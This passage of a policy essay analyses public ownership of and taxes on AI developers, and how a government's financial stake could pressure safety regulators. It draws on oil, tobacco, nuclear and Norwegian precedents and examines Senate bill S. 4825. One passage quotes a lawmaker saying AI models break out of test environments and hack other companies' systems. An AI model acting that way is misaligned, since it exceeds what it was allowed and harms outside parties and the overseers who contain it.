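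The government could reply that shareholders would keep all their existing shares, since the company would issue new ones. Each existing share would lose half its value, but courts do not usually treat a fall in value as a taking. *Horne* concerned physical goods, so a court could rule either way. If the challengers won on this argument, Congress would have to pay market value to keep the new shares, about $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate.

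A case could take years. In *Moore*, the Supreme Court ruled on a 2017 law seven years after it passed. American law also generally bars lawsuits to stop a tax before anyone has paid it, so a company might have to issue the shares first and sue to get them back. Meanwhile, the government could be voting half of the shares in every large AI company, and if it lost the case, it would be unclear what to do about the decisions made with those votes. Courts might allow an earlier lawsuit against such an unusual tax, since a refund in cash or shares could not reverse a board's decisions.

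A voluntary gift like the one OpenAI has discussed would avoid both constitutional arguments, because the company would consent. It could still lead to a shareholder lawsuit like the one over the Intel deal.

### Which of the three lasts longest

Public dividends have the strongest natural defenders, because a cut affects every household. That seems to protect the payment from abolition better than it protects its size. In December 2010, when Iran cut fuel and food subsidies, it began paying nearly all of its citizens a monthly sum worth about $45 each. Later governments kept the payment but did not raise it with prices, and ten years later it was worth only a few dollars. In Alaska, legislators cut the dividend openly by voting for smaller payments. Both cases suggest that a dividend set by law should rise automatically with prices and have its own source of money outside the yearly budget.

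| Instrument | How it has ended or shrunk | What restoring it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall tax | expiry, or repeal once it raised little | a new law |
| Government shareholding | sale, often under budget pressure | buying shares at the market price |
| Statutory dividend | smaller payments, or inflation | a vote for more spending |

A tax is the easiest of the three to remove and to bring back. Shareholdings last longer by default, but a single government can end one permanently. Because the largest profits from AI may be a decade away, a shareholding with legal limits on sale seems the better choice, if the law creating it can survive in court. A constitutional amendment would be the firmest protection. Alaska's has kept legislators from spending its fund's capital for fifty years. A federal amendment needs the support of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters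 of the states, and no AI proposal has that much support.

Some of this evidence is thin. The claim that governments repeal windfall taxes once they stop raising money rests mainly on the United States and Australia, and Britain has so far kept its levy despite falling revenue. The evidence that governments keep shares which pay them every year comes mostly from Norway and the two American mortgage companies, but Britain sold its BP shares while they were paying dividends. Sweden is the only case here of a new government dismantling a levy designed to build up collective share ownership, and its funds held a few percent of the stock market, far less than the half of each company that Sanders wants. The claim that public dividends last rests on Alaska and Iran. The evidence that governments sell shares acquired in a rescue is stronger, but those governments had promised to sell them from the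 start.

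## How a government's financial interest can reach the safety regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI company loses money when a safety regulator holds that company back, and legal limits on selling the shares would make this financial interest last longer. Windfall taxes and public dividends create a similar interest. It can affect the regulator in several ways, even if nobody orders the regulator to be lenient.

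### From public money to a regulator's decision

If a regulator delays a new AI model by six months and the budget already counts on tax from the developer, the finance ministry will have to cut spending, borrow or find the money elsewhere. This creates pressure against the delay, which is strongest when the tax pays for particular programmes, because the people who run and use them will then object too.

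A shareholding puts pressure on the government mainly through its share price. If the government has no plans to sell, it loses no cash when the price falls, but newspapers report the loss the same day. President Trump has boasted of the public's paper gain on Intel, and a minister who has done that will not welcome a regulator's decision that wipes out the gain. Tax receipts have no daily price, so the public learns of a shortfall months later, if at all, mixed in with everything else that affects the budget.

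A government that owns part of one developer but not its rivals also has a reason to favour that developer. The government gains if the regulator approves that developer's model first or takes longer to review a competitor's.

Voters who expect a dividend could add to the pressure, and they are more likely to oppose rules for the whole industry than a decision on one model. Senator Sanders's proposed $7 trillion fund would pay about $1,030 a person each year. If delaying one model cut the value of a $1.75 trillion company by 10%, the fund would lose 1.25% of its value and each payment would fall by about $13, which few people would notice. A pause that cut the value of every company in the fund by 10% would reduce each payment by about $103, or $412 for a family of four.

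Politicians who want a different decision can dismiss the head of the regulator, cut its budget, block its proposed rules or pass a law that exempts the company. They may not need to do any of this, because officials who know what a decision would cost the government may avoid making it. This self-restraint leaves no letter or phone call for researchers to find, so most of the evidence comes from comparing how regulators treat different companies or from investigations after an accident.

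In the United States, a government financial interest could affect safety regulation very directly, since the White House was discussing a stake in OpenAI while also deciding when the company could release its models.

### The price of one delay

Suppose the six-month delay would let competitors catch up, and investors would cut their valuation of the developer by 10%. If the developer were worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, it would lose $175 billion in value. A government with a 5% stake would lose $8.75 billion on paper, and one with a 50% stake would lose $87.5 billion.

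If a safety delay costs a developer $4 billion in profit above the windfall tax threshold this year, a 33% tax raises $1.32 billion less. If the developer would have earned less than the threshold without the delay, the government loses no windfall tax revenue. A treasury with only a windfall tax would therefore have no immediate financial reason to oppose a delay at a developer that is still making losses.

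Over a longer period the tax puts much more money at risk. Investors value a company on the profits they expect to keep after tax. With corporate tax at 21%, they keep 79 cents of each dollar, so a $175 billion fall in value means investors expect the company to earn about $222 billion less before tax, in today's money. The Treasury would lose 21% of that, or about $47 billion. A 33% windfall tax on the same profits would put another $73 billion at risk. A tax that can raise as much as a shareholding can therefore expose the government to the same losses.

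| Public's claim on the company | Loss from the delay | When the government would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% stake | $8.75 billion | the same day |
| 50% stake | $87.5 billion | the same day |
| Corporate tax at 21% | up to $47 billion | gradually, over many years |
| Windfall tax at 33% | up to $73 billion | gradually, once profits pass the threshold |

The tax figures are upper limits because companies have deductions and can move profits abroad. Even so, ordinary corporate tax probably gives the American government a larger financial interest in this company than a 5% stake would. Every government that taxes companies has such an interest, and many still regulate medicines, aircraft and banks strictly. A new tax or shareholding matters because it can make the interest larger or more visible, or tie it to particular companies.

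A 50% stake would make the government's financial interest much larger. The government would receive 21% of profits as tax and own half of the rest, about 60% in total. A 5% stake would raise its share only from 21% to about 25%, but anyone could look up the stake's value.

Ordinary tax also gives a government little reason to care which company succeeds. If the delayed developer's customers moved to its rivals, and the rivals gained $100 billion in value, the Treasury's expected loss would shrink from $47 billion to about $20 billion. The loss on a 5% stake in the delayed company would still be $8.75 billion. Like the Treasury, a fund that owned half of every large AI company would recover much of its loss from the rivals, so it would have little reason to protect one company from the regulator. It would, however, have a strong reason to oppose a rule that slowed all of them.

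### Public owners and environmental law

Regulators in many industries oversee both public and private organisations, so researchers can check whether they treat the two alike. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, did this for two American environmental laws. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

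Public and private facilities differ in ways other than ownership, so the researchers estimated how much ownership mattered after controlling for size, earlier violations, local income and unemployment, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Violating the air law in a given year | about 9% more likely |
| Serious or persistent violation of the air law | about 20% more likely |
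| Unsafe drinking water or wrong treatment | about 14% more violations |
| Failure to test water or report results | about 29% more violations |
| Fine after violating the air law | about 20% less likely |
| Any penalty after violating the air law | about 1% less likely |
| Formal action after violating the water law | about 3% less likely |

Public facilities broke the rules more often and paid fewer fines. The last two differences are small enough to be due to chance. The records cover nearly every facility, so the gaps did exist in those years, but this does not show that public ownership caused them. When the air comparison included all types of large polluters, public facilities still had more violations, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

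Konisky and Teodoro think the gaps come from politics. A public utility's managers need politicians to approve higher charges before they can pay for new equipment, and a fine on the utility takes money from the public the regulator serves. The regulator also cannot close a town's only waterworks. Public owners have political allies too. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a series of court cases over environmental rules while building the Tellico Dam, then obtained an exemption from Congress.

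Only some of this applies to a state that owns part of an AI developer. The developer could raise money from investors without asking a legislature, and its customers could go elsewhere if the regulator stopped it from selling a model. A fine would still cost its private shareholders money, and its managers would still answer to those shareholders. Most of the public facilities in the study belonged to local governments, so the federal and state officials who enforced the laws had no financial interest in them. The study is good evidence that regulators go easier on other parts of government, but much weaker evidence that money is the reason. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) reports that Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability.

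The political allies seem most relevant to AI. If half of a developer's profits went into a fund for schools or household payments, the company would have supporters in Congress that an ordinary company lacks, and those supporters could seek a legal exemption like the one Congress gave the Tellico Dam.

### Oil royalties and drilling safety

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers, and BP's well released an estimated 4.9 million barrels of oil. The American government owned no shares in BP, but it owned the seabed and made money by leasing it to oil companies and collecting royalties on what they produced. A single agency in the Interior Department, the Minerals Management Service, sold the leases, collected the royalties and enforced the safety rules.

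In 2008 companies bid more than $2.6 billion for drilling rights in the Chukchi Sea off Alaska. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed, concluded that political demand for lease revenue and pressure from the industry often combined to push the agency towards development over safety. Former senator Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairmen, went further, saying the conflict had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety", according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission's full report, quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, traced the problem to the agency's creation in 1982, which gave it a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

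According to the commission, the agency tried under several administrations to make companies run their rigs and supervise their contractors under a documented safety system. The industry objected, and the agency did not require this until September 2010, five months after the explosion. The agency also proposed to collect more data on accidents, but dropped the idea after the White House's budget office agreed with companies that it would cost them too much. As a result, no law required companies to report near misses. For two decades, the agency's budget for leasing and regulation stayed flat or fell while deep-water production boomed.

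It is less clear how much of this the revenue caused. Carrigan argues in *Reform in Real Time* that the story of a regulator corrupted by its role as tax collector became popular only after the spill. The staff who collected royalties worked in Colorado, far from the engineers and inspectors near the Gulf, and the two groups barely shared data. Before the spill, Congress mostly complained that the agency collected too little money, which would be surprising if the agency put revenue first. A 2009 bill proposed expanding its duties by combining it with the government's onshore leasing programme.

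Carrigan's explanation is that politicians and the public wanted more oil. Congress held 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, and only one between 1996 and 2009. In a Gallup poll in March 2010, a month before the explosion, Americans who put energy production ahead of the environment outnumbered those with the opposite view by seven percentage points. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many new deep-water leases to encourage drilling. A government that cared only about revenue would probably not have done that, although companies still had to bid for the leases, and lease sales reached records in 1997 and 1998.

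The two accounts are compatible. A government that wants cheap energy, jobs and lease revenue has several reasons to press its safety regulator, and the evidence does not show which of them delayed the safety rules. The commission's finding that demand for revenue was one of the reasons is still credible, because the commission investigated how the agency worked. The case shows that a government can compromise a regulator without owning any shares.

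The Interior Department divided the agency into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. Carrigan found that this changed little, because the leasing and safety staff still shared a New Orleans office and a computer system. The commission's chairmen objected to an early version of the plan because it left all the offshore divisions reporting to the same senior official.

As with offshore oil, the governments that would collect money from developers already have other reasons to want fast progress. For AI, these include competition with China and economic growth. Revenue would strengthen their preference for speed.

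### States that depend on cigarette sales

In 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states over the cost of treating smokers, agreeing to make yearly payments with no end date that would total about $206 billion by 2025. The payments depend on cigarette sales, so the states lose money when people smoke less, according to ProPublica's *Tobacco Bonds May Be Dangerous to Your State's Financial Health*. The 46 states received about $6.2 billion in the 2002 fiscal year, according to GAO's *Tobacco Settlement*. By the following year, 12 of them had issued bonds backed by future payments.

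The states' financial interest soon became visible in court. In 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay more than $10 billion to smokers who had sued it. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond, and it warned that doing so could make it miss its next payment to the states. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced that it and 36 other attorneys general had asked Byron to set the bond low enough not to affect the payments. They said they were acting for "innocent third parties", meaning the states and the citizens whose health programmes the money funded, not for Philip Morris.

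Byron reduced the bond, requiring Philip Morris to post a $6 billion note and $800 million in deposits, the Los Angeles Times reports in *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*. A spokesman for one of the attorneys general told CBS News that this was "good news for the states", which were waiting for their share of a $2.6 billion payment.

Five years after settling with Philip Morris over the harm its product caused, the states were asking a court to ease the bond requirement. The attorneys general argued reasonably that if the bond bankrupted the company, the smokers who won the case might lose their money too. Their claim that a missed payment would undermine efforts to stop young people from smoking was weak, because only four states were spending the minimum that federal health officials recommended on prevention, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Real Issue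 in Illinois Case is…*.

An AI developer could face a similar case. If its model caused a serious accident and the victims won tens of billions of dollars, a government that owned half the company would have to choose between supporting the victims and protecting the value of its shares. If it chose its shares, it could tell the court, as the attorneys general did, that it was protecting the public.

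The evidence that settlement money weakened tobacco policy is mixed. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) compared each state's payments per person with an index of how strongly the state worked to reduce smoking. It covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia at four points between 1999 and 2006. When a state's payments rose, its score on the index tended to fall.

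The estimate is too large to take literally. A 10% rise in payments, about $2.43 a person, went with a fall of 0.76 in an index that runs from roughly −2 to +4. Causation could also run the other way, because a state that reduces smoking receives less money. Payments were related only to the part of the index that measures money and staff, not to the strength of states' programmes and policies. This is better evidence that legislators spent the money on other things than that they protected cigarette sales. Michigan's legislators, for example, put three-quarters of it into a scholarship programme.

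A state that has sold its future payments to investors through bonds has less to lose if smoking declines. If dependence on sales were weakening tobacco policy, these states should therefore have become stricter than the others, but Jayawardhana and colleagues found no difference.

Some governments both tax cigarette companies and own shares in them. The Japanese government has held about 30% of Japan Tobacco, and *Survey Methods of the 2018 International Tobacco Control (ITC) Japan Survey* gives this stake as the likely reason for the country's weak rules. Japan ratified the international treaty on tobacco control in 2004, but by early 2020 it had not fully implemented any of the treaty's main measures and still allowed smoking in most indoor public places. Its strongest policy was its cigarette tax, the one measure that brings the government money. The tax made up 63% of the retail price,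 compared with the 70% that the World Health Organization recommends.

Japan is only one case, and other things may explain its rules. *Do health policy advisors know what the public wants?* reports that governments collect more than $167 billion a year in tobacco taxes, so nearly all of them gain from tobacco. Many have still banned smoking in bars and restaurants. The comparison fits the idea that a direct stake in one company matters more than tax revenue from a whole industry, but a convincing test would have to follow countries before and after they sold their shares.

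### Westinghouse and the nuclear regulator

In October 2025 the American government signed an agreement with the owners of Westinghouse, which designs nuclear reactors. The government committed to arrange at least $80 billion in financing for new reactors and to help them get permits and regulatory approvals, according to Hogan Lovells' *US government announces game changing nuclear partnership with Westinghouse, Brookfield and Cameco*. Once the government signs construction contracts, it will receive 20% of any cash that Westinghouse pays its owners above $17.5 billion.

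The agreement could also make the government a shareholder. If Westinghouse is worth $30 billion or more by January 2029, the government can require its owners to list it on the stock exchange. Newsio's *Trump nuclear power investment in Westinghouse could lead to IPO* (2025) reports that Grant Isaac, chief operating officer of part-owner Cameco, put the resulting stake at 8%. The profit formula gives a similar figure, since 20% of the $12.5 billion above the threshold is $2.5 billion, or 8.3% of a $30 billion company. The percentage would rise with the company's value, towards a limit of 20%.

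The threshold makes the government's position unusually sensitive to delays. If a safety problem cut Westinghouse's value by 10%, as in the AI example, from $30 billion to $27 billion, the government would lose its right to demand a listing.

Greg Jaczko, a former chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, warned about the deal within days. In Insurance Journal's *Deal for Nuclear Reactors Raises Safety Concerns* (2025), he links the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima to "insufficient regulatory independence". The White House replied that the deal contained no regulatory changes. But a government that has promised to help with approvals, and will profit from them, can influence a regulator without changing its rules.

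On the other hand, the regulator was already losing its independence. Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, four months before the deal, after Hanson had spoken out about the importance of the agency's independence. ProPublica reports that no president had fired a commissioner before. Three current officials, speaking anonymously, told E&E News for *How the NRC lost its independence* that the agency now makes major decisions only with the consent of the Energy Department or the White House, and sometimes at their direction.

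The administration wanted more reactors before it had any claim on Westinghouse's profits, which makes it difficult to blame the financial interest for the regulator's next decisions. Congress created the regulator in 1975 to deal with this problem, because the earlier Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and policed nuclear power. Allison Macfarlane, another former chair, calls that combination "almost definitionally a conflict of interest" in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump Administration Is Reshaping Nuclear Oversight*.

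Governments own the vast majority of the world's nuclear companies, according to Latitude Media's *Trump's Westinghouse nuclear deal comes with unresolved questions*. Of the three accidents Jaczko mentioned, only Chernobyl happened at a state-owned plant, while private companies ran Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A regulator can evidently be too weak whether the state or a private company owns the plant.

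### Whether an owner gains from safety

Supporters of public shareholdings can reply that a government with shares has more to lose from a disaster. BP had to pay tens of billions of dollars after the Deepwater Horizon accident, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, and its shareholders bore the cost. A government that owned half of the $1.75 trillion developer would lose $875 billion if an accident destroyed the company, so it would have a financial reason to support the regulator.

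Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how likely an accident is. Delaying the model costs the company $175 billion. If an accident after an early release would wipe out the whole $1.75 trillion, an owner who thinks only about the shares will prefer the delay when the chance of that accident is above 10%. The size of the stake makes no difference, because it changes the owner's loss from delay and expected loss from an accident in the same proportion.

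An owner with shares in the whole industry has somewhat more reason for caution. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the government suspended deep-water drilling, and companies that had nothing to do with the accident suffered too. Suppose an accident at one AI developer destroyed it and cut the value of the others by 10%. The $7 trillion fund would lose $875 billion on that developer and about $610 billion on the rest. The delay would be in the fund's financial interest if the risk of such an accident were above about 6%.

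The harm from AI may fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer. A criminal might use a model to attack hospital computers or make a weapon, and the victims might never be able to prove which model it was. Even if they could, shareholders would lose no more than their shares are worth. If the accident would do $10 trillion in damage to other people on top of destroying the company, the delay is worth its cost to society as a whole at any risk above about 1.5%. At risks between 1.5% and 10%, the company's owners would gain on average from releasing the model early, and everyone else would lose far more.

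Unlike a private shareholder, a government also answers to the people who would suffer the other $10 trillion in damage. At a 1.5% risk, the expected harm to them is $150 billion, more than the $87.5 billion that even a 50% stake would lose from the delay. A government that took all of that harm into account would support the regulator whether or not it owned shares. It could even be a better owner than a private investor. Trinity College Dublin's *Behind a smokescreen* makes this argument about state-owned tobacco companies, whose owners can ignore short-term financial expectations. The history of privatisation offers some support. Smoking boomed in several former Soviet countries after governments sold their cigarette monopolies in the 1990s without effective tobacco laws, The Examination reports. However, state-owned cigarette companies also earn more when people smoke more.

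But ministers may not count all of the harm. Some of it would affect other countries, and some might come after the next election, while the share price would fall on the day of the regulator's decision. If ministers gave the $10 trillion only a tenth of its weight, the expected harm to other people would count as $15 billion instead of $150 billion. With a 5% stake, they would still support the delay, because the government's shares would lose only $8.75 billion. With a 50% stake, the delay would cost the government $87.5 billion, far more than the expected harm and the risk to the shares, which together would come to about $28 billion. Ministers would then have a strong reason to want the model released.

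## Voting shares as a safety tool and the separation of owner from regulator

A government that owns half of an AI developer may want the company's models on the market quickly, but it could also use its shareholder votes to hold back a dangerous model. That voting power is part of Senator Bernie Sanders's case for his share levy, S. 4825. In his Senate office's announcement, he said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

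### Stopping a release from inside

An outside regulator knows what the law makes a company report and what its own tests find. A director can ask the engineers about recent failures and read the results before a release date is set. This matters because some of the danger comes before release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A board can halt a training run, but a regulator with power only over sales could not prevent incidents like these.

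Directors can also act on a risk that no law mentions, whereas a regulator has only the powers that legislators gave it. A new rule can take years of drafting, consultation and lawsuits, but a board can vote the same day, and its decision applies in every country where the company operates.

S. 4825, a U.S. Senate bill, would give the public's directors unusual freedom to use this power. It directs them to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders can normally sue directors who sacrifice the company's interests to an outside cause, but under the bill nobody could sue the public's directors for putting these goals ahead of the company's financial interests. The same protection would cover decisions of the whole board that advance the goals, so private directors who voted for them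 would also be protected.

The shield addresses a conflict between the interests of owners and the public. In the earlier example of a $1.75 trillion developer, the owners would gain on average from an early release even if the risk of a catastrophic accident were 5%, while the public would lose far more. A director who answered only to the owners would release the model, but one with a duty to public safety could refuse without having to show that the delay would be profitable.

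The public would have to wait for this protection. The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law, but congressional leaders would have no deadline for sending the president lists of candidates for commissioner. The president would have 30 days after receiving a list to nominate each commissioner, and the Senate would then have to confirm them. The commissioners would still have to find directors and get them onto the boards.

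### Whether half the votes are enough

According to the U.S. Senate sponsor's summary of the bill, the commission that manages the shares would use them to "block decisions that hurt the American people". Half of the votes is enough to block a merger or any other decision that needs shareholders' approval. But managers can usually release a model without asking shareholders, and often without asking the board. If a board had five public and five private directors who split along those lines, a motion to stop a release would tie and fail, because the bill has no rule for breaking ties.

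The commission could probably gain more control at a listed company, because many private shareholders never vote. If the owners of 70% of the private shares voted, the commission would cast 50 of every 85 votes, or 59%. At many American companies the candidates with the most votes win the seats, so the commission could elect the entire board, and the bill tells it to seat as many directors as its shares allow. A tie would be more likely at a company with a few large owners who always vote. A 50% stake might therefore give the commission full control of Anthropic, which is listed, but lead to deadlock at OpenAI, which is not.

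Congress could give the government a safety veto over an AI company without buying or taking half of it. A golden share, like the one the government holds in U.S. Steel, could let its holder forbid the release of a model that failed a safety test. If the share paid no dividend and could not be sold, the government would gain nothing from a release. But an official who can veto releases and has no money at stake is effectively a safety regulator, and should have to give reasons and face appeals like any other regulator.

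### Who would cast the votes, and for what

The president would have to choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, but the bill sets no minimum number of names, so a leader could submit just one. The lists would constrain a president very little if the president's own party controlled both chambers. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, however, so President Trump would have to choose from their lists if the bill were law.

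The bill's limits on removing commissioners may not hold. The law on the Federal Trade Commission sets the same limits, and in March 2025 Trump fired two of its commissioners without accusing them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Under the bill, the commission's staff would have even less protection, because the chair could hire and fire them outside the civil service rules.

The bill does not guarantee that any commissioner will be a safety specialist. Its sponsor's summary lists a seat for AI safety expertise, but the text requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems. A former product manager at a developer would qualify two years after leaving. The public safety seat can go to a representative of national security interests, who might want faster development to stay ahead of China. Sanders could fix the requirements for both seats by changing a few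 words, and ordinary company boards do not have to include safety specialists either.

The five goals are a harder problem, because the bill does not rank them. Solvency is a more modest goal than profit, so commissioners could support a delay that cost a rich company a tenth of its value but left it solvent. But a developer with $70 billion in commitments due within a year could argue that a delay threatened its survival, and the bill would make that a legitimate reason to release the model. Commissioners could also cite worker welfare to block a safe model that replaced jobs. Almost any decision serves one of the goals, so it would be nearly impossible to show that a commissioner had neglected the duty. Ranking public safety first would make the duty easier to enforce.

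The American Action Forum also objects that private directors might change their positions for fear of government retribution, and that companies could use the public's directors to lobby for regulations that keep out competitors. Fear of retribution might help safety if the commission cared about safety, and harm it if the commission wanted speed. Lobbying is a danger either way, since a large developer could support strict safety rules mainly because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them.

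The think tank's main complaint is that one owner would sit on the boards of rival companies, but that arrangement could also help with safety. A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to its competitors, so each has a reason to keep going even if all of them would prefer to slow down. An owner of half of every company could make them all wait. Yet the bill forbids the commission to use its votes at competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. Holding back the same kind of model at Anthropic and OpenAI for six months would probably count, so the bill seems to forbid the most valuable safety use of common ownership. Congress could exempt safety decisions, but directors who wanted to limit competition could then describe a delay as a safety measure. A regulator doesn't have this problem because its rules apply to every developer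 by law.

The public would also learn little about how the commission used its power. Every quarter the commission would have to publish how it voted its shares, but not why, and most safety decisions would never reach a shareholder vote. A yearly report would cover the positions taken by "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, but another clause bars commissioners from those boards, so the report would be empty. The drafters probably meant the commission's representatives, and the mistake would be easy to correct. Even a corrected report could leave out the company's confidential information, which would often include the test results behind a decision. Regulators also keep such information confidential, but American agencies usually have to explain their decisions, and companies can challenge those decisions in court. The bill's liability shield would rule out most legal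 challenges to a board.

### Rules that keep the shareholder out of regulation

Critics of voting control want the government to be a passive owner and leave safety to a regulator that has nothing to do with the shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer and regulator at once without firm barriers between the roles. Six rules could help, each blocking a different kind of influence.

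| Rule | Influence it blocks | Influence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting shares | ministers directing the company through its board | the government's loss when the share price falls |
| Arm's-length fund | ministers' orders to the people who manage the shares | ministers' knowledge of what the shares are worth |
| Index of the whole industry | favouring one developer over its rivals | opposition to rules that slow every developer |
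| Regulator with its own budget and fixed terms | threats to dismiss officials or cut their funding | a law that exempts the company |
| Receipts paid into the general budget | lobbying by programmes that live on AI money | the finance ministry's interest in the total |
| Ban on trading shares for lighter rules | bargains made when the government acquires the shares | favours that nobody has to ask for |

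Non-voting shares are the simplest of these, but they give up everything Sanders hopes to do with votes. A promise to vote with management is a poor substitute. The government has made that promise at Intel, with limited exceptions, and this gives the board nearly a tenth of the votes in most disputes with other shareholders. If a government must hold ordinary shares, it could split its votes in the same proportions as the other owners, so that its stake never changes the result.

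An arm's-length fund puts the shares in the hands of managers whom ministers cannot instruct. The Hoover Institution essay recommends as a model the board that invests Canada's public pension money, more than C$700 billion. An independent process chooses its directors for their expertise, the board appoints its own managers, and changing the law that governs it takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. Norway's oil fund is also well run, yet its parliament still argues about which companies it should exclude. Congress went further in the 1930s because it worried about the power that large shareholdings would give Washington. It limited the Social Security pension reserves to special government bonds, so the system held no stakes in companies that it could influence or want to protect.

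Some advocates want the fund to be blind, meaning that the owner does not know what it holds. S. 4825 requires commissioners to put their own investments in a blind trust, which works because the trustee can sell them and buy something else. The public's half of each AI company could not be hidden this way, because everyone would know that the government owned it and newspapers would report its value.

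An index of AI developers alone would still lose value when a rule slowed them all. Suppose the $7 trillion fund gradually exchanged its holdings for shares in the whole stock market, and AI companies made up a fifth of that market. A rule that cut AI companies' value by 10% and left other companies unaffected would cost the fund $140 billion instead of $700 billion. But the public would give up most of its special claim on AI's gains, which is the reason for having such a fund.

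A regulator needs money that politicians cannot withhold after an unwelcome decision. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, receives $15 million a year, according to *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The draft law it describes would authorise $100 million, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year. A fee on developers could replace that vote. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at about $108 billion a year in the third quarter, so a 0.1% fee would raise slightly more than the $100 million. The law should fix the total and divide it among the developers. If it fixed the percentage instead, the regulator's budget would shrink whenever it kept a product off the market.

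Kalash suggests paying the returns on public shares into a separate AI fund instead of the general budget, and using them for things like retraining and cheap computing for schools. Schools that relied on the fund would then lose money when a developer did, so they would have a reason to defend developers, as the recipients of oil and tobacco money did with those industries. Paying the returns into the general budget avoids this, but it also makes the arrangement easier to abolish because fewer people would miss it. One compromise is to invest the returns in a broad fund and pay for programmes or dividends from that, so that nobody's payment depends much on AI companies.

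Kalash also wants a firm rule that public ownership brings no waiver from liability, competition law or model-safety regulation. Companies have a reason to seek one, since giving up a few percent of their shares may cost less than strict regulation. Nobody would write such a bargain down, so a workable ban would have to forbid visible acts. For example, it could stop the government from accepting shares from a company while one of its models is awaiting approval, and require every agreement between them to be published. It would also have to cover the government's demands, since the administration obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of approving a merger. A compulsory levy leaves less to bargain over because a formula sets the number of shares. S. 4825 also forbids using the fund's money to rescue an AI company, although Congress could still pay for a rescue from other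 sources.

### Norway's three bodies

Norway has kept these roles apart in its oil industry for more than fifty years. In 1972 it founded Statoil to do business and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate to provide technical oversight, while a ministry kept responsibility for policy. The directorate handled both resource management and safety until 2004, when the government moved safety into a separate Petroleum Safety Authority.

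The authority has criticised the state's own company. In 2010 Statoil, which was 67% state-owned, lost control of a well at the Gullfaks field. The authority concluded that only chance had prevented a major accident, and it ordered the company to change how it planned its wells. One case does not prove that the separation works, but a regulator protecting the state's investment would probably not have published that conclusion.

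Other countries have had less success with the same design. *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Thurber, Hults and Heller, 2011) compared ten oil-producing countries and found that a country could develop its oil successfully without separating the roles. Separation worked where the state had capable institutions and politicians faced real competition. Angola's Sonangol and Malaysia's Petronas supervised other oil companies while running their own businesses, and both countries attracted a good deal of foreign investment. Nigeria separated the roles on paper, with poor results. The study suggests that countries whose officials lack expertise keep the roles together until they gain it.

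That advice applies only partly to AI, because the study judged countries by how well they developed their oil, and a company that supervises itself can produce oil efficiently and still be dangerous. The United States has the strong political competition that the study associates with success, but its institutional capacity in AI is more doubtful. A testing centre with $15 million a year has to assess companies such as Anthropic, which would spend that much in about two hours if it spread the $70 billion due in the next twelve months evenly.

 

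### A regulator in the Commerce Department

Three bills in Congress would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive of the three, sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test the models. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Jacobs and Representatives Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release.

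The SAFE draft considerably weakens the case for voting shares. Evaluators inside a company could see much of what a director sees, and they would test models before the company used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could also limit how fast developers' capabilities grow, an industry-wide slowdown that S. 4825 seems to forbid its own commission from arranging. A director would still have power over everything else the company does, including the choice of chief executive. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

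The Secretary would also have a financial interest to consider. The Commerce Department ran the CHIPS Act grants that became the government's stake in Intel, and one of its lawyers warned the company about rejecting the deal. Stopping AI models would tend to reduce demand for chips. If that cut Intel's share price by 10%, a stake worth $24 billion would lose $2.4 billion. That is a small loss for a government, but it would be visible the same day, and officials in the same department would have to answer for it. The conflict would be much more serious if the department also received the 5% of OpenAI that the company has discussed giving away, because the Secretary could then be deciding whether to block a model from a company the government partly owned.

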